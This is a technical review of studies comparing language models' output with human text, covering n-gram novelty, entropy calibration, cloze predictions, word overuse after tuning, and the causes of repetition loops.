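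Hunter raised a further objection in a 2025 reply, cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025). According to the reply's title, Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence, and linguists generally hold that grammatical rules refer to them and not to word counts. In the experiment with the verb marker, the supposedly natural rule put the marker directly after the verb. A network can learn this rule from adjacent tokens without representing phrases. The result shows a preference for short distances, but not necessarily for rules about phrases.

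Xu and colleagues (2025) studied languages whose word orders, as Ziv and colleagues describe them, are implausible given the general tendencies of human languages, but not impossible. Ziv and colleagues argue that such tendencies may come from general learning mechanisms or from the demands of efficient communication. If so, a network that also learns implausible orders less easily might be subject to the same pressures as people, which would not settle the dispute about an innate language faculty. Whatever the cause of the human tendencies, a network biased towards some word orders could still learn the rarer orders of a real language inaccurately.

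### Do different architectures share their biases?

Michaelov and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.93 between the log-probabilities of their transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. The early agreement is stronger evidence of a shared bias than the late agreement, since any two good models of English must agree to some extent. After 80 steps, the models had seen only about 42 million tokens and were still far from good models of English.

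The cause may still be the training objective rather than the architectures. All the models minimized log loss, and word frequencies improve predictions at every position in the text, whereas knowing what tends to follow a particular word helps only after that word. Any network that learns in small steps might therefore learn word frequencies first. Testing this would require changing the training objective while keeping the architectures the same.

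Every word occurs equally often in all 64 of White and Cotterell's languages, so word frequency can't explain why a model learns some of them better than others. The languages differ only in word order, and the transformers' results on them differed from the LSTMs'. Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments on Boolean functions also found differences between the two architectures on patterns that depend on several inputs at once. Architectures may therefore learn short n-grams in the same order but differ in how easily they learn patterns that span a whole sentence. However, the evidence for a difference comes mostly from LSTMs, and Mamba and RWKV might behave more like transformers on such patterns.

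Kallini and colleagues also trained a second set of GPT-2 models without positional encodings, the codes that mark each token's position, and the results again supported their main findings. English's advantage over its altered versions therefore does not depend on those codes, at least in networks as small as theirs.

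## Comparing generated text with the corpus

Another way to test a model is to draw a large sample of its writing, count words, phrases or sentence patterns, and compare the counts with those in human text. This doesn't require an artificial language or known true probabilities, so it works for large models trained on real text. But the result also depends on the decoding rule and the choice of human text, and changing either one reverses some published findings.

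### Word frequencies, length and stop words

In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, Meister and Cotterell (2021) trained several networks on English Wikipedia, sampled a million texts from each, and compared them with a million held-out texts from the same source. For each property, such as length, they measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 1. A gap of 0.48 for length means that, at some cutoff, the percentages of generated and held-out texts shorter than the cutoff differ by 48 points.

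They generated text with plain sampling, top-p sampling and beam sampling. Beam sampling extends five partial texts in parallel and at each step keeps the five most probable of the sampled extensions. The table gives the distances for two of their models. Stop words are common function words such as "that", and symbols are numbers and punctuation.

| Model | Decoding | Length | Stop words | Symbols |
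|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Plain | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.081 |
| Transformer | Top-p | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Transformer | Beam | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.205 |
| LSTM | Plain | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
| LSTM | Top-p | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.048 |
| LSTM | Beam | 0.516 | 0.382 | 0.271 |

The decoding rule made far more difference than the architecture. Earlier work had claimed that language models favor texts that are too short, but Meister and Cotterell suggest that the decoding rule may have caused this. The transformer predicted individual words better than the LSTM, with a test perplexity of 23.5 against 49.3, but under plain sampling the LSTM matched human text better on all three properties.

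They also examined Zipf's law, which holds that the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/kˢ, with s close to 1. Under plain sampling, the transformer's rank frequencies were only 0.0037 away from those of human text, and both were about 0.15 away from the law. The text that followed the law most closely came from a model that counts three-word runs, used with beam sampling, and it was the worst text of all. Agreement with Zipf's law is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a language well.

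The models did worse on vocabulary growth, which is how the number of different words rises as a text gets longer. Transformers with top-p sampling came closest to human text, but they used too few different words in long texts. Every model's distance from human text increased with length. Meister and Cotterell conclude that top-p sampling often brings generated text closer to natural language. Their results support this for vocabulary growth and, in three of the four neural networks, for symbols. For length and rank frequencies, plain sampling was closer to human text in all four networks.

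### Correct totals from a wrong model

A model's probabilities may be wrong even if its generated text matches the corpus on some statistics. One model in the section on theory learned from a source that produces only "sun sun" and "rain rain", but it chose each word independently. Its word frequencies and text lengths are exactly right, but half of its texts are "sun rain" or "rain sun", which the source never produces. Counting 2-grams would reveal this error, but another model could match all 2-gram frequencies and still get longer patterns wrong.

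Such comparisons can also miss errors in the frequencies of rare words. Meister and Cotterell report that most of their models capture the frequencies of individual words well, with distances below 0.015. But this distance is the largest difference in frequency for any single word, and that word will nearly always be a very common one. They note that restricting the comparison to roughly the thousand most common words hardly changed the result. A model could give thousands of rare words several times too much or too little probability without affecting the distance.

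LeBrun and colleagues used known probabilities to measure how much models underestimate rare sentences. Counting sentences in generated text also cannot reveal this error, because most long sentences would not occur even once in a million samples. For common events, a large sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant. Meister and Cotterell therefore expected nearly all their significance tests to reject equality, so the sizes of the distances matter more than the test results.

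### How much of the text is new

The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training corpus. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) measured it for GPT-2 and for an LSTM and two transformers trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They gave the Wikipedia models 1,000 held-out passages of 512 words, had them continue each one for 1,000 words with top-k sampling at k = 40, and compared the output with the original continuations.

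The models produced fewer new short phrases than people did. About 2% to 3% of their 2-grams were new, compared with 6% in the real continuations, and 17% to 22% of their 3-grams were new, compared with 31%. For n-grams longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text, so most of it was not copied in long stretches, although GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. The Wikipedia corpus contains 159 formulaic articles about an annual rowing race, and all three models trained on it reproduced the same 100-word run, which appears 56 times in the corpus.

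Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, found the opposite pattern in Pythia. They built an index that can look up n-grams of any length in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. In the 12-billion-parameter model's output, 8% of 2-grams were new, against 5% in human text. For 10-grams the order reversed, with 93% new in the model's output and 98% in human text. (One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the abstract and the percentages agree.)

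| | Wikipedia models | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 103 million words | 334 billion tokens |
| Decoding | Top-k, k = 40 | Plain sampling |
| Prompt | 512 words | None |
| Human text for comparison | Held-out text from the same corpus | Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus |
| Short n-grams | Less novel than human text | More novel than human text |
| Long n-grams | More novel than human text | Less novel than human text |

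### Why the two studies disagree

The decoding rule can explain the disagreement about short n-grams. A pair of tokens that never occurs in a huge corpus usually ends in a low-probability token, and top-k sampling removes most such tokens. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia's sampling in similar ways, its text also became less novel than human text. McCoy and colleagues found that raising k, p or the temperature makes text more novel. The excess of new 2-grams under plain sampling fits the evidence from artificial languages that models give too much probability to garbled text.

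For long n-grams, the choice of human text matters more. Merrill and colleagues also compared Pythia's text with the Pile's held-out validation set. Pythia's text was more novel than the validation set at every n, which agrees with the earlier study for long n-grams. The validation set had very low novelty because much of it also occurs in the training data. A quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% occurred there in full, counting only the first 1,000 tokens of each document.

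Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger model and corpus may explain the disagreement. But among the eight sizes of Pythia they tested, larger models wrote fewer new n-grams at every n, so model size alone should have lowered Pythia's share of new 2-grams. That share was instead above the human level. The effect of corpus size is harder to judge because no experiment varied it separately.

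Merrill and colleagues prefer the later human text because they want to know whether models copy more than people do. The validation set is better for measuring distortion because it comes from the same process as the training text, duplicates included. By that standard, Pythia-12B copies too little. At each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the training text. This run averaged 29.9 tokens in the validation set and 6.2 in Pythia's output. Fully duplicated documents make up only 2.4% of the validation set but contribute about 12 of the 29.9 tokens, because such a document with 1,000 tokens has an average run of about 500.

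The later human text also differs from the Pile in content. Many of the long runs that Pythia copied were software licenses and standard lines of program code, including a 64-token run that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. A perfect model of the Pile would also generate these, but Reddit posts and scientific papers seldom contain them. Some of Pythia's apparent copying may therefore reflect what its corpus contains.

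Merrill and colleagues also found that Pythia predicts the last token of an n-gram better if that n-gram occurred in its training data, and better still if it occurred often. This alone does not show excessive memorization, because phrases common in the corpus are also more likely in new text from the same source.

### When entropy grows with length

A different comparison uses the model's own probabilities. Entropy calibration asks whether a model is as uncertain about its own text as it is about human text. With P as the target distribution and Q as the learned one, the two quantities are

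H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x)

L(P‖Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

The model's entropy, H, is the average negative log-probability it assigns to its own texts, and its log loss, L, is the average it assigns to human texts. A model is entropy calibrated if H and L are equal. A perfect model always is, so we can tell from a gap that a model has an error, even though nobody knows P. But a flawed model can also be calibrated. The flawed weather model from the first section gives all four notes a probability of 0.25, so its entropy and log loss are both 2 bits.

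Braverman, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) and found large gaps. The table gives both quantities as perplexities, which can be read as the effective number of choices for the next word or token.

| Model | Training text | On human text | On its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM with a convolutional input layer | 1B Word | 29.8 | 49.4 |
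| Transformer | 1B Word | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The entropy of GPT-2's generated text is about 1.4 bits per token higher than the model's log loss. The two were close at the start of a text, but the entropy rose as the model kept writing. Mistakes probably accumulate, because the model's own text becomes its context, which never happens in pretraining.

A low log loss does not prevent this. Suppose that at every step a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a token that would never appear there in human text, and that after such a token it writes completely random ones. Log loss is measured on human text, so this flaw adds only 0.0014 bits per token. Yet after 1,000 tokens, 63% of the model's texts have become random. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a normal entropy of 3 bits per token, the average entropy by then is about 11 bits.

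Braverman and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If the model's KL divergence from the source is ε per token, the gap between its log loss and its entropy per token can grow, at worst, in proportion to √(εT) for texts of T tokens. The bound limits the size of the gap but does not imply that the gap will be large or determine whether the entropy will be too high or too low.

### Larger models and the supply of rare words

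*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines whether the problem disappears as models grow. Cao and colleagues tested base models from four openly released families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). Given 128 tokens of human text, the models continued Wikipedia passages, stories written in reply to prompts on Reddit, and solutions to programming problems. The tests used 5,000 examples per dataset and samples of up to 1,024 tokens.

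The models' log loss on human text stayed constant or fell slightly over the length of a text, while the entropy of the text they generated rose. Larger models predicted human text better, but on the Wikipedia passages and stories, the entropy of their output rose about as fast as it did for smaller models. On code, it rose more slowly for larger models.

To explain this, Cao and colleagues propose a simple model of how rare words cause trouble. It stores the counts of m training tokens and writes by drawing from the tokens it has seen. Whenever it writes a token that it saw only once in training, it derails and produces high-entropy text from then on. The entropy then grows with length at a rate proportional to the chance of drawing such a token. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, this chance is on average

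C × m^(1/α − 1)

where C depends only on α. With more training text, the model sees some of the old rare tokens again, but it also meets new ones from the tail. For α = 1.5, ten times as much text cuts the chance of derailing by about 54%. For α = 1.1 the reduction is only 19%, and as α approaches 1 it disappears.

Cao and colleagues compared these predictions with measurements of how the gap between entropy and log loss changes with model size. An exponent of 0 means the gap stays the same as models grow, and a more negative exponent means it shrinks faster.

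| Dataset | α of its word frequencies | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap by a factor of 10 would take ten billion times as much data. At −0.13 it would take about 50 million times as much, and at −0.35 about 700 times. These figures assume that data grows in proportion to model size, because Cao and colleagues fitted the exponents to the number of parameters. They suspect that the newer families improve faster because of changes in their training data, but the developers of Llama and Qwen have not published the details.

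The theory is consistent with the slower improvement on text than on code, but three datasets are too few to confirm it. The predicted value for Wikipedia is also questionable, because α is below 1 there and the formula does not hold in that range. The simple model assumes that rare tokens cause derailment, which the experiments do not test. Code may be easier for other reasons, such as its strict syntax. One could test the assumption by inserting rare but appropriate words into human text and measuring whether the model's entropy rises afterwards.

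The human text may also be a poor match for the models' training data, which mixed many kinds of text. Even a perfect model of such a mixture is not necessarily calibrated on Wikipedia alone, because it may continue a passage in the style of another source. This mismatch cannot fully explain the rise in entropy, because Braverman and colleagues found the same rise in models they compared with text from the models' own training source. The rise is thus good evidence of a real distortion that larger models had not overcome, at least up to 72 billion parameters in these families.

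### What truncation and temperature cost

People seldom see this rise in entropy because they sample at a lower temperature or truncate the distribution. Both raise the log loss on human text. For example, a perfect model of the weather source has an entropy and a log loss of 0.81 bits for the word after "sun". Temperature 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits but raises the log loss to 0.94. Truncation can make the loss infinite, because a human text may contain a token that truncation has removed.

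Cao and colleagues found this trade-off in real models at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. They treat a higher log loss as a loss of diversity, because it means the model covers less of what people write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar across model sizes, which fits the finding that large and small models have similar gaps between the two.

The loss of diversity also shows in the n-gram counts. Merrill and colleagues found that lowering Pythia's temperature to 0.5 cut the share of 10-grams that were new from 93% to 71%. McCoy and colleagues found that any change in decoding that lowered the output's perplexity, their rough measure of quality, also made the output less novel. With top-p sampling at 0.95, GPT-2 came close to human text on both measures.

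In theory, the trade-off is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probabilities of whole texts to a suitable power, then rescaling them to add up to 1, can align entropy with log loss without increasing the log loss. Ordinary temperature differs because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose a text can begin with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and that A has only one possible continuation while B has 100 equally likely ones. Temperature 0.5 leaves the first choice at 50% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling them raises A to about 99%, because each text that begins with B has a probability of only 0.005 before squaring.

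Nobody can compute this rescaling for real language, because it requires a sum over all possible texts. Braverman and colleagues therefore tried a simpler correction that depends only on how uncertain the model will be one token later. It lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's generated text by about 20 points.

Cao and colleagues prove that a more manageable method would also work. It adjusts each candidate token's probability according to the expected entropy of the text that would follow, so a rare but harmless name could keep its probability while an equally rare token that leads to confusion would lose some. In the example with A and B, it gives the same 99%. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict this future entropy accurately. As they describe it, the method needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, which comes to more than 50 million predictors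 for 1,024 tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary. They call the method impractical, but it shows that truncation discards more than it has to.

### How people guess the next word

A cloze test asks people to continue an unfinished sentence, and a word's cloze probability is the share of people who choose it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models' predictions with an existing set of human answers for 3,085 sentences, with at least 100 answers per sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". The 2.8-billion-parameter model ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest.

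The version of that model trained on text without duplicates agreed best with people, but its probabilities correlated with the human ones at only 0.49. It also gave common answers too little probability, with words that three quarters of the participants chose receiving about 0.25 on average. The true shortfall may be larger, because Jacobs and Grobol measured only the probability of each answer's first token, which other words can share.

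They describe this as miscalibration, but human guesses are not the target distribution. As Wagner and Abend's coin example showed, guessing an outcome and estimating its probability call for different answers. If 60% of real texts continued with "swarm" and every participant guessed the likeliest word, "swarm" would have a cloze probability of 1, but a perfect model would give it 0.6. Participants may also avoid words that leave the sentence incomplete. A smaller Pythia model had "new" among its top five continuations, which is plausible in running text but an unlikely answer in a cloze test. To allow for this, Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only words that people had given. Most answers still received too little probability, although the most popular ones may have received slightly too much.

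Larger models matched people more closely and 5-gram statistics from Wikipedia less closely. The rank correlation with those statistics fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This supports the finding by Michaelov and colleagues that small models rely more on short runs of words. Removing duplicates from the training text also weakened the correlation with 5-gram statistics and improved the match with people, so some of that reliance comes from repeated passages.

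### What tuning adds to the choice of words

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers several possible sources, including the pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, and human feedback. It points out that a word can be more common in a chatbot's output than in scientific abstracts without being more common than in the training text as a whole. Overuse relative to one kind of writing therefore does not prove that pretraining caused a distortion.

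Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of later training by comparing the base and tuned versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Both models continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The table shows how often some words occurred per million.

| Word | Base model | Tuned model |
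|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The exact ratios are unreliable, because a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a sample of this size. Some words on the full list, such as "radar", probably have nothing to do with style. Still, the tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them significantly more often than they appear in the real second halves of the abstracts. Most of the excess for these words therefore seems to come from later training.

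Juzek and Ward suspect human feedback in particular, the stage in which developers train the model towards the answers that raters prefer. To test this, they made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair had similar length and content, but one contained many of the suspect words and the other few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly from African countries, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After Juzek and Ward excluded careless responses, about 4,000 choices remained, and participants preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of them.

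The preference is in the expected direction but is too small to explain the whole increase. Suppose the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the preference odds, which is 0.096 here. With β at 0.1, the formula for reward-based tuning in the first section implies that the ideal tuned model would multiply the wordier version's probability relative to the other by about 2.6, whereas the frequency of "nuanced" rose about 80-fold. Real raters may have stronger preferences, and the base and tuned models also differ in other training, such as instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward consider those differences an unlikely cause but do not rule out other contributions.

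### Style and sentence structure after tuning

Base and tuned models also differ in broader measures of style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared human and generated English texts along several dimensions of style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall. An older base model from OpenAI, davinci-002, also came very close. The study suggests that davinci-002 benefited from having no instruction tuning and no training on text from earlier language models. The much newer Llama model did even better, which suggests that the lack of tuning matters more. Decoding also made a difference, since a version of GPT-3.5 that simply continues text did very well at temperature 1 and very badly at temperature 0.

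Tuning also seems to narrow the range of sentence structures. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often a reply reuses grammatical rules from the previous turn of a conversation. Base models were at or near the human level, while every tuned model was above it. Tuned models' replies also shared more rules with unrelated turns than base models' replies did, which suggests that tuned models rely more on common structures whatever the other person writes.

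*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) looks for templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as determiner-adjective-noun. It examines eight models, including OLMo-7B Instruct, whose developers released both its pretraining text and its tuning data. Researchers can therefore check whether a template was already common in the pretraining text or became common only in the tuning data. But all eight models are instruction-tuned, so finding the training stage at which a template becomes too frequent would also require samples from their base versions.

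## Repetition loops in base models, and whether data or network causes them

A repetition loop is visible in a single text, unlike most of the differences described in the previous section, which appear only in counts over many texts. For example, when GPT-2 Large used a search for highly probable text to continue a story about unicorns in the Andes, it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over.

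Greedy decoding can trap even a perfect model in a loop, so finding a fault in the model requires showing that it gives repetition more probability than its training text warrants. Researchers disagree about whether the training text or the network causes loops.

### How often models loop

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. The paper counted a continuation as looping if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

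| Source of the text | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| People | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |

Keeping more partial texts in beam search seems to reduce looping, but largely because the texts get shorter.

Under plain sampling, GPT-2 looped no more often than people did (about 11 texts in 5,000, compared with 14). Its learned distribution therefore does not give these loops too much total probability, at least within 200 tokens. An excess tendency to loop may be partly masked, however, because plain samples from GPT-2 also contain too many unlikely tokens, which can interrupt loops.

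The more common measure is the share of duplicate n-grams in a text, as in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019):

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (number of n-grams)

If a 100-token text is one ten-token sentence repeated ten times, only 10 of its 97 4-grams are different, so its rep-4 is 90%. In that paper, greedy decoding produced a rep-4 of 44.2%, against 0.6% for human text. *Learning to Break the Loop* also reports 44.2% for greedy continuations of Wikipedia passages, but only 1.4% with top-p at 0.9, close to the 1.1% for human text.

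Rep-n also counts harmless repeats, such as a second "of the", and it rises with text length. An average of 44% could mean that nearly half the texts loop throughout or that all of them repeat moderately.

### How a repeated sentence becomes more probable

In the text "I love oranges. I love oranges.", both occurrences of "oranges" follow "I love", but the second also follows a complete copy of the sentence. *Learning to Break the Loop* compared a model's probabilities for such pairs, then added more copies of the sentence, up to 100. The model was a 750-million-parameter transformer that the researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. For each copy, they measured the average token probability, the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy, and the share that had also become the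 model's top choice.

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even in the random strings. All three measures rose with further copies, then levelled off. This is the self-reinforcement effect, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* had already reported for the vast majority of the phrases it tested, regardless of length.

The effect is strongest for sentences to which the model initially assigns a high probability. Sentences from Wikipedia and books reached a higher level than random strings, and after fewer copies. In the appendix of *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability. The more probable groups reached higher token probabilities, and more of their tokens became the model's top choice.

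This suggests how greedy decoding gets caught:

1. It writes a sentence entirely from the model's top choices, so the sentence is probable from the start.
2. If the model begins the same sentence again, the earlier copy raises the probability of each following token, which was already the top choice the first time.
3. The second copy raises the probabilities further, so a third becomes more likely still.

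Sampling can break a repetition loop because any token it draws may differ from the repeated text. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always repeats the sentence, but sampling produces another exact copy only 12% of the time.

Because the researchers supplied the copies themselves, their experiment measures how strongly a model continues a repetition, but not how often it starts one. They also do not determine whether the cause is the architecture or language itself.

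### When continuing a repetition is correct

*Learning to Break the Loop* contrasts self-reinforcement with human writing, where people rarely repeat whole sentences. In its Wikipedia corpus, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. But that is the rate across all sentences. A model in a loop is predicting what follows a repetition, where the rate can be very different.

For example, suppose that one text in 10,000 is repetitive, such as a log file or a chant, and each sentence in it repeats the previous one with probability 0.95. In all other texts, that probability is 0.0001. About 0.02% of all sentences then repeat the one before, as in the Wikipedia corpus. A perfect model of this source would make the following predictions.

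| Repetitions so far | Probability that the text is of the repetitive kind | Probability of another repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 95% |

The perfect model also shows self-reinforcement, including the levelling off. A person who had read the same sentence twenty times in a row would expect to read it again, even if they were sure the text must eventually stop. Self-reinforcement is therefore not in itself a distortion. To find a distortion, researchers would have to collect real passages in which a sentence has occurred several times in a row, and compare how often it occurs again with the probability the model gives to another repetition.

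The same reasoning may explain why models so often end up repeating themselves after a mistake. Most mistakes produce strange text with no clear continuation, so the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Text that has become slightly too repetitive is also unlike most of the training text, but it has one obvious continuation. Following it makes the text more repetitive and the same continuation more probable. If this is right, a better model should make the first mistake less often but continue an established repetition just as confidently. This does not explain why the first mistake happens, which could be due to the data or the network.

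*Learning to Break the Loop* also tried to remove the effect by training the model on repeated copies of a sentence to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy, while continuing ordinary training on real text. Under greedy decoding, rep-4 fell from 44.2% to 22.0%. Perplexity on real text also fell slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. Repeated sentences are so rare in real text that perplexity would hardly change even if the model's confidence in repetition had been correct, so this result doesn't show that the confidence was an error.

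### Words that many others lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* places the cause in language itself. It treats text as a chain in which each word depends only on the one before, and defines the inflow of a word j as the sum of its probabilities after every word i in the vocabulary:

inflow(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i)

This differs from how frequent the word is, because frequency weights each preceding word by its own frequency f(i):

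frequency(j) = Σᵢ f(i) × P(j | i)

Suppose that 200 rare verbs are each followed by "in" half the time. Together they add 100 to the inflow of "in". But if each verb makes up one millionth of the text, they add only 0.01 percentage points to the frequency of "in".

A text that leaves a high-inflow word soon comes back to it, because so many words lead there, and it may then take the same path again. To make this precise, the paper puts all the probabilities P(j | i) into a table B and defines an average repetition probability,

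R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

where m is the average number of words that can follow a word. The trace, tr, adds up each word's chance of returning to itself after 2k steps, which is long enough for two rounds of a loop of k words. Under greedy decoding m is 1 and R can become infinite. With more possible successors, the paper derives an upper limit on R that grows with the inflow.

The derivation has several gaps. Lowering an upper limit on R does not necessarily lower R. A chain without memory cannot show self-reinforcement, since a word's probability never depends on how often the text has repeated itself. The paper extends its result to models with memory by assuming that their probabilities differ from the chain's at random, by zero on average. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because it always makes repetition more likely.

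The paper's experiments are also inconclusive. Translated sentences with more high-inflow word pairs contained more repetition, but sentence length could explain this, since longer sentences have more pairs of every kind and more room for repetition. The researchers then merged such pairs into single tokens, turning "involved in" into one unit, and trained new models. On Wikipedia text, the best version produced 15.6% duplicate n-grams, against 19.1% to 19.5% for top-p sampling without merging. Human judges scored 120 texts per method for repetition, giving the merged model 3.40, top-p sampling 3.38, and greedy decoding 3.34. Greedy decoding scored about the same as the others despite producing 73% duplicate n-grams, so these scores seem too insensitive to show whether merging helps.

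In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues separated the effects of inflow and repetition by varying which pairs they merged. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia and measured duplicate 2-grams in its greedy continuations.

| Merged pairs | Share of training words | Rep-2 of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47.1% |
| All high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Only those repeated within a passage | 8.1% | 43.6% |
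| The same number of random high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 52.4% |

Merging random high-inflow pairs did not help, while merging only the repeated ones worked nearly as well as merging all high-inflow pairs. Inflow seems to matter only where it coincides with repetition in the text. But the differences are small and the paper lists only one random seed, so some of them could be due to chance.

### Training on more or less repetitive text

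People repeat themselves for good reasons, such as naming the subject of an article again. Li and colleagues tested whether these natural repeats in training text lead a model to loop. They took five collections of text (Wikipedia, web pages, court opinions, and two sets of scientific papers), sorted each collection's passages by rep-2, and divided them into six parts of equal word count. They then trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each part and had all models from the same collection continue the same test passages with greedy decoding.

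Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Li and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Depending on the collection, the same rep-2 in the training text could also lead to different rep-2 values in the output.

Sorting changes more than the number of repeats. The most repetitive parts probably also contain more lists and formulaic articles, which may encourage loops for other reasons, such as by making the most probable next sentence resemble the last one. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training text affects looping, but weaker evidence that the repeats themselves cause it.

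Li and colleagues also observe that the models amplified repetition more than tenfold. Most of this amplification probably comes from greedy decoding. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, which also used a model trained on Wikipedia, greedy decoding produced 40 times as many duplicate 4-grams as appear in human text, while top-p sampling produced only 1.3 times as many.

A further test used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, whose output had a rep-2 of 47.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies with a rep-2 of 5.5%, lowered this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on Wikipedia passages in the same format, with a rep-2 of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. Li and colleagues infer that fine-tuned chatbots rarely loop because their tuning data contains little repetition. But the two datasets also differ in content and style, and Alpaca's replies are presumably shorter,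 so a model trained on them may stop before it loops.

### Hiding repeated words from attention

Li and colleagues devised repetition dropout, which keeps the training text the same. During training, they found every 2-gram that occurred more than once in a passage and, with probability 0.6, hid all its occurrences from the network's attention. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but often without access to their earlier occurrences. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. After training, all the models could attend to every word again.

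| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Court opinions | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

The figures are rep-2 scores for greedy continuations. On Wikipedia, hiding repeated words removed 79% of the duplicates, while hiding random words removed only 19%. Repetition dropout also worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. After three passes of fine-tuning on Wikipedia, the model's rep-2 was 54.3% without repetition dropout and 11.4% with it.

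This is the strongest result for the data account, but it does not separate data from network as cleanly as Li and colleagues suggest. They describe their method as regulating how much repetition the training data contains, but it changed the network's opportunity to learn to use earlier occurrences of a phrase, while the text and the words to predict stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that this learned habit is largely responsible for loops under greedy decoding. Learning the habit requires both repeats in the training text and a network that can copy, for example through induction heads.

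Copying earlier words also helps models predict real text. On Wikipedia, hiding repeated words raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, an increase of 0.36 bits per token, whereas hiding random words added only 0.10 bits. Li and colleagues also examined 300 cases of repeated 2-grams in Wikipedia. Almost half were repeated for grammatical reasons, about a quarter because of the article's topic, and the rest were fixed phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of the later one fell noticeably only for topic words. Models thus seem to learn copying mainly to predict names and other topic words, and greedy decoding then copies too much.

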